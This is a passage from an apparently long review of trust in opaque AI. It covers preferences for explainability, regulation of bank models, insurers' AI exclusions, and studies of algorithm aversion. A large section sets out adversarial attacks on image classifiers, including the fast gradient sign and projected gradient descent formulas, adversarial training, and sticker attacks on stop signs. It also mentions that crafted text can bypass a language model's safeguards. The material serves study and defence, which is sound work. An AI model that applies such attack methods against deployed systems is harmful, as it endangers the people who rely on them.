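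The overall preference for accuracy was modest too. The published test statistics imply that the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference, so many answers probably favoured explainability. The slider may also have biased answers towards accuracy, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well it can be explained. A real buyer might be choosing between 90% and 85% accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues add that defining accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes may have made it sound more valuable.

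These studies measured what people value in hypothetical systems, and someone can value an explanation without distrusting a system that lacks one. The results are still evidence against a simple version of the black-box account, in which people refuse to rely on any important system that nobody can explain. Participants wanted explanations for important decisions, but on average they would accept less explanation in exchange for fewer mistakes.

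Two citizens' juries in the UK considered the same choice at much greater length. Each had 18 members of the public and met for five days. In each of four scenarios, the jurors voted for one of three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. They favoured accuracy in the two healthcare scenarios, but valued explainability at least as much as accuracy in the other two.

Jurors who favoured accuracy cited the effects of decisions on individuals and society and the chance of more efficient services. Those who favoured explainability said it would help people learn from a decision and improve their prospects, and help humans find and correct biases. This suggests that the value of an explanation depends on what someone can do with it as well as on the stakes. A patient mainly needs the diagnosis to be right, but a rejected job applicant can use the reasons to prepare a better application.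 Thirty-six people are too few to represent a whole country, although after five days they probably understood the question better than most survey respondents.

Doctors may see the matter differently from patients. Hatherley and colleagues describe interviews in which some medical practitioners wanted an AI system to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to draw their attention to suspicious areas of an image. One of the second group said that for this purpose the system "doesn't have to be very accurate". Such practitioners may care more about why the system picked out an area than about how often it is right. Hatherley and colleagues argue that designers should take these preferences seriously even if they are mere prejudice, because an accurate system doesn't help patients if their doctors won't use it.

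### Banks have to justify their models to others

Companies can have reasons other than distrust to avoid opaque models. Banks, for instance, have to show regulators that they understand the risks of the models they use, and tell customers why they refused them credit.

The main American advice on the first duty is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. It is mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators treat complexity as a source of risk and advise banks to validate a model, normally before they first use it. Validation includes examining the model's design, assumptions and data, comparing its outputs with actual outcomes, and having independent experts challenge it.

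Opacity makes a model's design hard to examine, but the regulators do not treat it as a bar. When a bank cannot easily evaluate the theory behind a model, they suggest that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical. A bank can therefore use evidence of a model's performance to make up for some of what it does not know about how the model works. The regulators also recognise that a supplier may withhold the code, data or method of a model it sells, but they still expect the bank to learn about the model's design and performance and to keep checking its results.

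The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and AI agents. The regulators consider both too new and fast-changing, and let each bank choose suitable controls. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the three regulators planned to request information about how banks use these systems. For now, banks have the least official guidance on the most opaque models, which could discourage cautious banks from using them but could equally leave bolder banks free to go ahead.

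The duty to explain a refusal of credit is stricter. It comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau circular states that it applies to lenders who use complex algorithms. According to Visbanking's *CFPB*, an article on the circular, these lenders must still give the "specific, principal reasons" for a refusal, and cannot use an inadequate understanding of their own technology as a defence. The bureau changed the regulation under the Act in April 2026. A summary by the law firm Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists the removal of a test for indirect discrimination among the main changes, but lists no change to the duty to give reasons.

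A lender could therefore be convinced that a neural network predicts defaults better than any other method and still hesitate to use it. The lender could add a program that estimates which facts about an applicant most affected the prediction, but if the estimate is wrong, the lender will give the applicant a false reason.

### What insurers said about opacity

The insurers that sought to exclude AI from their policies in late 2025 mostly gave reasons other than opacity. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, which summarises the *Financial Times* report on AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, presents fears of "systemic, correlated losses" as the main concern. Mosaic, an insurer that did cite opacity, was not one of the three. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, lists "black-box issues" as only one of many business risks from generative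 AI.

The exclusions have since spread. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year. It also cites an April press report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. According to the paper, insurers are retreating because they cannot work out what to charge.

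Correlated losses are a large part of this. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an AI failure in a given year. On average, it will pay out $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total will nearly always fall between $70 million and $130 million, so the insurer can set a premium with some confidence. Now suppose all the companies use the same language model, and a single defect would hit every one of them at once. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer would now expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in claims in the other, which could bankrupt it.

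This problem would exist even if anyone could read the model, because every customer would still depend on the same product. But a readable model might help engineers find a defect before it caused losses.

Insurers also lack a useful record of past losses. CSIS lists cases in which AI systems produced or spread false content, at costs ranging from 812 Canadian dollars in a case involving an airline's chatbot to $25 million for an engineering firm that was deceived by a deepfake of its executives. The amounts vary so widely, and the data cover so few years, that nobody knows what a typical claim will cost.

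Opacity makes AI risks harder to price mainly because clients keep information from insurers, who often don't know which AI models a client uses, what it uses them for, or whether anyone checks the results. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and found that it was not always clear whether a client used AI at all. Without this information, the riskiest companies gain the most from buying cover, and a company may become careless once insured. CSIS considers this lack of information the most basic obstacle. Clients could provide much of what is missing by disclosing how they use AI, and independent auditors could check those disclosures, without anyone understanding the inside of a neural network.

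According to CSIS, Munich Re did its own evaluation of an AI mortgage-screening tool and insures the tool's performance, while underwriters at Beazley ask clients how they manage AI before offering cover. Such specialist policies are still small, with limits of at most $25 million to $50 million per client. They suggest that an insurer can cover an opaque product if it can test the product and limit its own exposure.

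### Opaque experts and unexplained medicines

Critics of the demand for explanations point out that people routinely rely on things they don't understand. Hatherley and colleagues collect several versions of this argument. The cardiologist Eric Topol notes that doctors use electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression without knowing how it works. The philosopher Alex John London gives the example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. Human experts are no more transparent, because they are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons after the fact. A doctor who accepts a colleague's opinion may therefore also be relying on a black box.

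London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models is a "lethal prejudice", because patients will die from errors that a more accurate model would have avoided. Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison is a powerful argument against banning opaque AI altogether, but they think it is compatible with preferring an interpretable system where one is available.

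The comparison with human experts is limited because experts can give reasons that others can check. A doctor's stated reasons may not reveal how she reached her judgement, but if she says she suspects cancer because a lesion has an irregular border, a colleague can look at the border. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. A doctor can give a justification even when her account of her own thinking is wrong. She can also answer further questions and lose her licence if she is negligent, which makes it easier to contest her decisions and assign blame.

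Medicines are a better comparison because they show that a long record of good results can persuade people to rely on something they don't understand. Doctors worry less about lucky correlations and unexpected failures when a medicine has such a record. But not knowing how it works is still risky. Nussberger and colleagues borrow the term "intellectual debt" from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain for answers that people gain without understanding them. A drug that works for unknown reasons may have dangerous side effects that nobody can predict when it is combined with another drug. Hospitals could face a similar problem if they used one AI system to diagnose patients and another to decide who receives scarce treatment.

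An AI model's track record may also stay relevant for less time than a medicine's. Aspirin is the same chemical it was a century ago, while a developer can replace a model within months, and the old model's results are then only indirect evidence about the new one. Models, unlike aspirin, are also used to make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and a good track record doesn't help someone contest a decision about themselves.

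London's argument also assumes that interpretability reduces accuracy. This is often true, because developers usually make a model interpretable by keeping it small or restricting it to simple rules, but Nussberger and colleagues note that it is not always true. Hatherley and colleagues add that the effect of an accurate diagnosis on a patient's health depends on what doctors and patients do with it. They may make better use of a slightly less accurate system that they understand.

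### When explanations make people trust too much

Developers can try to avoid the trade-off by keeping the accurate black box and adding a second program to explain it. Hatherley and colleagues describe several such methods. One highlights the words or image regions that most influenced an output. Another finds an earlier case that closely resembles the new one, such as a retinal image showing the same disease.

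These explanations only approximate what the model did, and it may be unclear how faithful they are. Some researchers try to solve this problem by proving explanations correct. Even an accurate explanation may not help. If a program highlights part of a breast scan and the doctor sees nothing wrong there, the highlighting gives her little reason to change her mind. The right explanation also depends on the audience, since one that helps an engineer debug a model may mean nothing to a doctor.

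In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged the tone of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

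In another set of experiments from the same year, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a model simple enough for them to follow, which left no doubt that the explanation was faithful. Participants who could see how the model worked predicted its output better than those who saw it as a black box. But they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

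Explanations can therefore raise people's trust in a system without making that trust better calibrated. This might satisfy a company that only wants to overcome its customers' distrust, but a patient is better off with a more suspicious doctor than with one who accepts a wrong diagnosis because it came with a plausible explanation.

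## How small input changes alter a model's output

The edge detector in the first section changed its answer when one of its two pixels went from 0 to 0.1. Photo classifiers can change their answers when no pixel value shifts by more than 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary digital image can record. This is partly because they have far more inputs, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one.

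### Why tiny changes add up

Image classifiers commonly take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above 0 and "dog" if it is below.

Someone who knows the weights can push the score up by raising every number that has a positive weight and lowering every number that has a negative one. If each number moves by ε, each adds 0.01 × ε to the score and nothing cancels out. With n numbers and weights of size m, the shift is:

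n × m × ε = 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Random noise of the same size has a much weaker effect. Suppose each number goes up or down by 1/255 on the toss of a coin. Each change then adds either mε or −mε to the score, with an average of 0 and a variance of m²ε². The variances of independent changes add up to nm²ε², and the typical shift is the square root of that total:

√n × m × ε ≈ 388 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

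The chosen changes therefore move the score √n times as far as the random ones, or about 388 times here. If the classifier converts its score s into a probability with the usual formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the chosen shift of 5.9 can raise the probability of "cat" from 5% to 95%, while the random shift of 0.015 takes it from 50% to 50.4%.

If a photograph has a score of 1, random noise would have to shift that score by 66 times the typical amount to change the answer, which in practice never happens. An attacker could change the answer by altering about a sixth of the photograph's numbers by one step each. Engineers could test this classifier on noisy copies of the photograph for years without seeing a failure, even though an image very close to the original would cause one.

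*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported this weakness in real networks. Its clearest demonstration used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, made the digits barely readable, yet the network still labeled about half of them correctly. Noise chosen to cause errors reduced accuracy to 0% with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

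Real networks are not simple sums, so the factor of √n needs a more general argument. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that the factor also holds approximately when the boundary between one answer and another is curved, provided that the boundary is flat enough near the image. The paper measures distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, whereas ε limits the largest single change. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) finds the same scaling for several other types of random noise.

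Fawzi and colleagues also considered attackers with limited control, who can combine only m randomly chosen directions of change out of n. The smallest change that alters the model's output is then about √(n/m) times what an attacker with full control would need. An attacker with 1% of the directions needs a change only ten times as large, which may still be too small to notice. On four real networks, the measured sizes were on average within 10% of this prediction. Almost entirely random noise can therefore still be dangerous if someone controls a small part of it.

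### How an attacker finds the worst direction

An attacker can use the gradient to find the worst direction in which to change a deep network's input, since the network has no single list of weights that shows it. The gradient gives the rate at which the network's error would grow if each input value rose slightly. Developers already compute gradients to train networks, so the calculation takes little compute.

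Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y the correct label and θ the network's parameters. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the output is, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every value moves up or down by exactly ε.

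In the edge detector, "edge" led "no edge" by 2 − 27t − 2s, where t is the rise in the first pixel and s is the fall in the second. The attack brightens the first pixel and darkens the second by the same amount, ε, which reduces the lead to 2 − 29ε. The answer changes once ε exceeds about 0.069.

Goodfellow and colleagues' attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST images at ε = 0.25, a setting that leaves the digits easy for people to read. The network's average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%, so a user could not have spotted the errors by looking for low confidence.

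The gradient at the starting point becomes less accurate as the input moves away from it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore used projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size is α. The projection Π pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point within that limit, because different starting points may lead to different failures.

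Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but with very similar losses, and the researchers conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. This was a reason to treat the attack as a serious test, but they acknowledged that there could be isolated points with much higher losses that they had not found.

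A network appears less robust when the attack is stronger. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks classified 56.1% of images correctly under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of the iterated method and 45.8% under twenty. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

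These percentages are called robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. They are upper limits, because a better attack could find failures that the first one missed. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, explain that testing can show only that a system has at least a certain number of failures, while security requires assurance that it has at most a certain number.

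Researchers now usually report results under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that counts an image as safe only if all four fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) shows why the combination matters. One of its face classifiers had a defence intended to keep the training data private. It got 88.8% of faces right under Square, an attack that tries out changes without using gradients, but only 0.9% under a gradient attack and none under the full combination. A classifier of the same design with no defence went from 95.8% accuracy to 0%. The value of ε was 0.031, or about 8/255.

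### Adversarial training and its cost

The main practical defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network while they train it. Mądry and colleagues expressed the aim as a single formula:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The inner part finds the permitted perturbation δ that does the most damage to the current network. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that damage. In practice, a developer takes a batch of training images, runs several steps of projected gradient descent on each, and then does an ordinary training step on the altered images with their correct labels. The developer has to run the attack again for each batch because every training step changes the network.

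Adding random noise to the training images would take much less computation, but it hardly works. In tests on MNIST by Goodfellow and colleagues, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. Training with each pixel moved up or down by ε at random lowered the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on images from the one-step attack lowered it to 17.9%. Random noise helps less because its changes mostly cancel out, as the arithmetic above shows, so the network seldom trains on the cases on which it fails.

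Mądry and colleagues found that when ε was large, a network trained on the one-step attack could learn to resist the narrow range of perturbations that attack produces but have no resistance to the iterated attack. Training on the iterated attack avoided this, but each step needs its own gradient calculation, so a seven-step attack makes training take several times as much computation. This training also needs a larger network. Some of their small networks could learn to classify ordinary digits, but when trained on attacked digits, they gave the same answer for every image.

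Adversarial training also usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. The table gives the results for the most robust network on each test set. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column compares all the defended networks on each test set with undefended ones of the same or a similar design.

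| Test set | ε | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best undefended accuracy | Average cost of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 8.52 points |

The average loss of accuracy is most reliable for ImageNet, where Bunzel could compare every network with an undefended one of the same design. For CIFAR-100 he could do so for only 10 of 38 networks, and among those the loss was about 14 points. The newest networks on the leaderboard dated from 2024. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) more recently tested four leading defended networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, and confirmed accuracies from 42.2% to 62.3% under AutoAttack.

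Robustness has improved a great deal since undefended networks scored zero, but the best ImageNet network in the table still fails on 38% of photographs when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 4/255. It gets 21% wrong without any attack, so the attack accounts for the other 17%. A company that adopts such a network accepts extra mistakes every day to defend against an attack that may never come. That trade-off may make sense for a system that screens for malware but not for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

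The defence also protects only against changes of about the size the developer chose. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for a small network design trained on CIFAR-10 with the iterated attack. Accuracy was 46.95% at ε = 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, the last being little better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

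### Why adversarial examples exist

Inputs with adversarial perturbations are called adversarial examples. Researchers disagree about why networks are so vulnerable to them.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are too close to linear. A ReLU network is not a single weighted sum, but developers choose its parts to behave much like one because this makes training easier. Tiny changes could then add up in a deep network much as they do in the cat and dog classifier. As evidence, they showed that models with no hidden layers have the same fault. One such model, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, got 99% wrong under the one-step attack with ε = 0.25. The attack also works on deep networks, which fits the theory because the attack assumes that the loss changes linearly with the input.

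*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each region of inputs that activate the same neurons, and its slope can change where two regions meet. If the theory were strictly true, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. The researchers found that the two lay in different regions, and that a line in the direction of the attack crossed more boundaries than a line in a random direction. They concluded that this falsified the theory's basic assumption.

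That conclusion seems too strong. The number of boundaries shows how often the slope changes, but not by how much, and a path with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. The results of Fawzi and colleagues, which depend on fairly flat boundaries between answers, suggest that real networks are close enough to linear for the arithmetic to be useful. The linear account is still incomplete, because if networks were exactly linear within the permitted range, twenty steps would reduce accuracy no more than one. On Mądry and colleagues' defended network, twenty steps reduced accuracy by ten points more than one step did.

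Another explanation is that networks rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that people do not use or notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10. They altered each training image slightly so that a network would assign it to another class, chosen at random, and then gave the image that wrong label. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "ship". A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images, when guessing would have scored 10%. The new network can only have learned this from the alterations, so they must have contained real information about the classes.

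This theory explains why an attack on one network often works on another, because networks that learn from similar data should pick up the same hidden patterns. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for one network and gave them to a second with a different number of neurons, which misclassified 20.3% of them but made no errors on digits with larger random noise. If the theory is right, adversarial training should also reduce accuracy, because it stops a network from using patterns that are helpful but easy to disturb.

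The theory could suggest that a network without these fragile patterns would classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues cite some support for this from studies in which images designed to change the output of an adversarially trained network also changed people's judgements. Their own experiment shows that the resemblance is limited. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers gave conflicting answers, such as "lion" and "race car", and asked sixty people to choose between the two answers.

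Each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images it had helped to generate. The average had to be 50%, because each image was made to provoke disagreement between two of the classifiers, and exactly one of them had to match each person's choice. The similar scores do show that none of the four was closer to people than the others. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the images agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Resistance to small changes evidently does not make a classifier classify images as people do, although the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

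The two explanations are compatible. Near-linearity explains how many weak influences can add up to a different answer, and the theory of hidden patterns explains why a network gives weight to those influences. If the second theory is right, adversarial examples and opacity are partly the same problem, because an explanation limited to what people can see in an image will leave out some of what the network used.

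### Blur, weather and unfamiliar data

The factor of √n comes from a calculation that assumes every value changes independently and by a tiny amount. Fog or a smeared lens changes many values together and by larger amounts, so these natural perturbations may be harmful even though nobody chose them to do damage.

If the values in the cat and dog classifier change together in blocks of 100, and the weights within each block have the same sign, the changes within a block no longer cancel out. The typical shift then becomes √100, or ten, times larger, which is about 0.15 for changes of 1/255. Fog could easily change each value by 50/255, which would increase the shift to about 7.6, more than the attacker achieved with much smaller changes.

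Researchers use corruption benchmarks to measure the effect of natural perturbations. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich applied 15 kinds of damage, including blur, snow, fog, sensor noise and heavy compression, to the ImageNet test photographs, each at five strengths. ResNet-50, a standard network, correctly classifies about 76% of the original photographs but only about 39% of the damaged ones. On RobustBench's leaderboard for corruptions, a stronger network from 2022 correctly classifies about 81% of the originals and 68% of the damaged versions.

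These figures are averages over damage that the researchers picked in advance, whereas AutoAttack searches for the worst change to each image. Scores of 68% on corrupted images and 62% under attack therefore do not mean that the two problems are about equally serious. How often a network will fail also depends on how common fog or blur is where it is used, which neither benchmark measures.

Natural perturbations seem easier to defend against. Training ResNet-50 on images distorted in many different ways has raised its score on damaged photographs to about 53% with no loss of accuracy on clear ones. Adversarial training is not a good substitute. Dong Yin and colleagues found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) that it improved resistance to noise and many kinds of blur but made networks worse at handling fog and low contrast.

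Distance in pixel values can be a poor measure of how much an image's content has changed. Turning a photograph by a few degrees, for example, leaves its content unchanged but can alter most of its pixels by far more than 8/255. Logan Engstrom and colleagues showed in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2019) that searching through small rotations and shifts is enough to find errors in image classifiers, and that training against small pixel changes does not reliably prevent these errors.

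Networks can also do worse on new, unaltered photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set. Local robustness around the old test images would not have ruled out this drop, because the new photographs are not perturbed versions of the old ones.

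### Typing errors, rewording and formatting

Language models first divide text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. A typing error can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar pieces, so a change that a reader barely notices may give the model quite a different input.

Early measurements suggested that the layout of a question could greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied only formatting, such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between a question and its answer. The accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the same task differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats.

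Part of this sensitivity may come from how researchers score the answers. Many benchmarks mark an answer wrong if it is not in the exact form expected, or score a model by the probabilities it assigns to fixed options. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Andong Hua and colleagues tested seven language models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions. When they used another language model to judge whether each answer had the right meaning, scores varied much less between versions. A person would often have accepted answers that the stricter method rejected. But answers in the wrong form may still cause problems for companies that feed them into other software.

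Chatbots can also give different answers to the same question. To separate this variation from the effect of wording, Lennart Meincke and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania asked two OpenAI models each question 100 times. In their 2025 report *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, polite wording greatly raised accuracy on some questions and greatly lowered it on others, but these effects largely cancelled out over the whole test. A benchmark average can therefore look steady even when rephrasing a particular question would produce a better answer.

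Small changes can also affect medical advice. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues altered patients' messages without changing the clinical facts, such as by adding typing errors, extra spaces or uncertain language. Across four language models, these changes increased recommendations to manage the condition at home by about 7% to 9%. Patients who write less fluently could therefore get worse advice and be unable to tell, because each sees only the reply to their own message.

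Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the systems in use in late 2026. Deciding what counts as a perturbation is also harder in text than in images. A doctor may learn something about a patient from a message full of hesitant phrases, in which case the right answer might change too. Carefully chosen text can also bypass the safeguards that a developer built into a model.

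### Whether attacks work outside the laboratory

In laboratory attacks, the attacker usually has a full copy of the network and can set every pixel exactly. A common objection is that a real attacker may have neither advantage.

A copy of the network helps an attacker a great deal but is not essential. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, and an attack such as Square needs only the network's outputs. Such attacks are weaker against defended networks. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of images correctly when the attacker had its parameters, but 64.2% when the attacker used a separately trained copy. A company can therefore gain some protection by keeping its model secret, but this makes the model more opaque to everyone else.

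The second assumption matters more for cameras. A driver's position, the light and the camera all change the pixels, and any of these may stop a carefully chosen pattern from working. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Jiajun Lu and colleagues printed altered images of stop signs and photographed them from different distances and angles. The network recognised most of them correctly, even though the alterations had worked on the original digital images.

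Other researchers then designed perturbations to survive such changes. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues placed black and white stickers on a real stop sign in a pattern optimised for many viewing conditions. Their classifier misread the sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The stickers were plainly visible, unlike attacks that change every pixel imperceptibly. Lu and colleagues replied that the stickers did not fool standard object detectors, which find signs in a whole scene, whereas Eykholt's classifier received pictures already cropped to the sign. Eykholt's group later produced patterns that did fool some detectors.

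*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), by Ningfei Wang and colleagues, tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most did not carry over to other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than academic papers had suggested. One likely reason is that many of these systems store a sign once they detect it, so an attack that hides the sign in most frames still fails if the system detects it in one.

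These results support the objection in part. A failure rate from a laboratory attack on a single network is a poor estimate of how often a complete product will fail, because the rest of the product may catch the error. But at least some commercial systems failed consistently, so the results do not show that complete products are safe. Buyers would need evidence about the whole product under the conditions where it will operate.

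## What visible failures do to trust

Sensitivity to noise can cause distrust only if people see or hear about a network's failures and then rely on it less. Otherwise, it may be a good reason to distrust the network, but it doesn't explain why people do. Psychologists have often studied how people react to a machine's mistakes, but usually with ordinary mistakes such as a poor forecast.

### Algorithm aversion

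Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers. Participants read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates, as a percentile. A statistical model also predicted these percentiles from the same data.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and learned the true results. Another saw the model's forecasts and the results, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

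People who had watched the model perform were much less likely to bet on it. They had seen it make plenty of mistakes, but its forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average, while people's own were off by about 27. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even people who had seen the model beat the human forecaster chose it significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing the human's mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

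In another task, participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing both sets of forecasts was less strongly linked to rejecting the model in this task, with published test statistics implying correlations of 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline studies, compared with about 0.38 in the admissions task. A large advantage in accuracy may partly make up for visible mistakes, although the participants and payments also differed between the tasks.

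Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable, because people had expected far too much of it. In the larger airline study, participants estimated how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right.

| Forecaster | Estimate by people who had seen no forecasts | Estimate by people who had seen both | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Participant | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |

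Experience roughly halved both estimates and brought them closer to the truth. The costly mistake was then choosing the worse forecaster. In the same study, among people who expected the model to make a greater number of perfect forecasts than they would, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it perform, compared with 55% if they had.

Benedikt Berger and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Watch Me Improve* (2021). People relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they did not know, but relied less on the algorithm than on the human after seeing both make mistakes. The difference disappeared when the algorithm visibly improved with practice. A sense of control also helps. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), Dietvorst and co-authors report that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

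### Algorithm appreciation

People who have not seen an algorithm fail often prefer it to a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, had people estimate things such as a person's weight from a photograph or a song's popularity, then revise their estimates after receiving advice. Participants gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made the forecasters' answers less accurate.

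This is compatible with algorithm aversion. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' control group were more confident in the model than in themselves, and only people who had watched the model make mistakes lost that preference. People also respond to hearing about a good record. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed experiments that other researchers had presented as evidence that patients always prefer a human, and found that patients preferred the AI when they knew it had performed better.

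In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people generally trusted an AI system more as they saw that it was accurate, but trusted it less after relying on it had backfired. A user's trust may therefore depend on how recently relying on the system has backfired, as well as how often.

Sometimes people react to errors less than they should. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool that drew ten diagrams from written instructions and got one, three or five of them wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. At the success rates participants had seen, that chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so bids fell by 6 cents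 while its value fell by 20. But participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagram, so low bids may partly reflect doubts about themselves.

### Mistakes on easy inputs

An adversarial example looks trivially easy to a person, so experiments that vary the difficulty of the inputs a system gets wrong are more relevant to how such failures affect trust.

Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed people 30 labeled sentences, each describing either a laptop or a jacket. The experiment had three versions, each with eight wrong labels, so the labels were 73% accurate in every version. When the errors fell on easy sentences, such as one about pockets and a hood, people thought 66% of the labels were right. They thought 73% were right when the errors fell on difficult sentences, and 78% when the errors fell on sentences that could have described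 either product. The estimates rose partly because people tended to accept the labels they saw on harder sentences, and so missed errors there. The experiment measured perceived accuracy, not trust.

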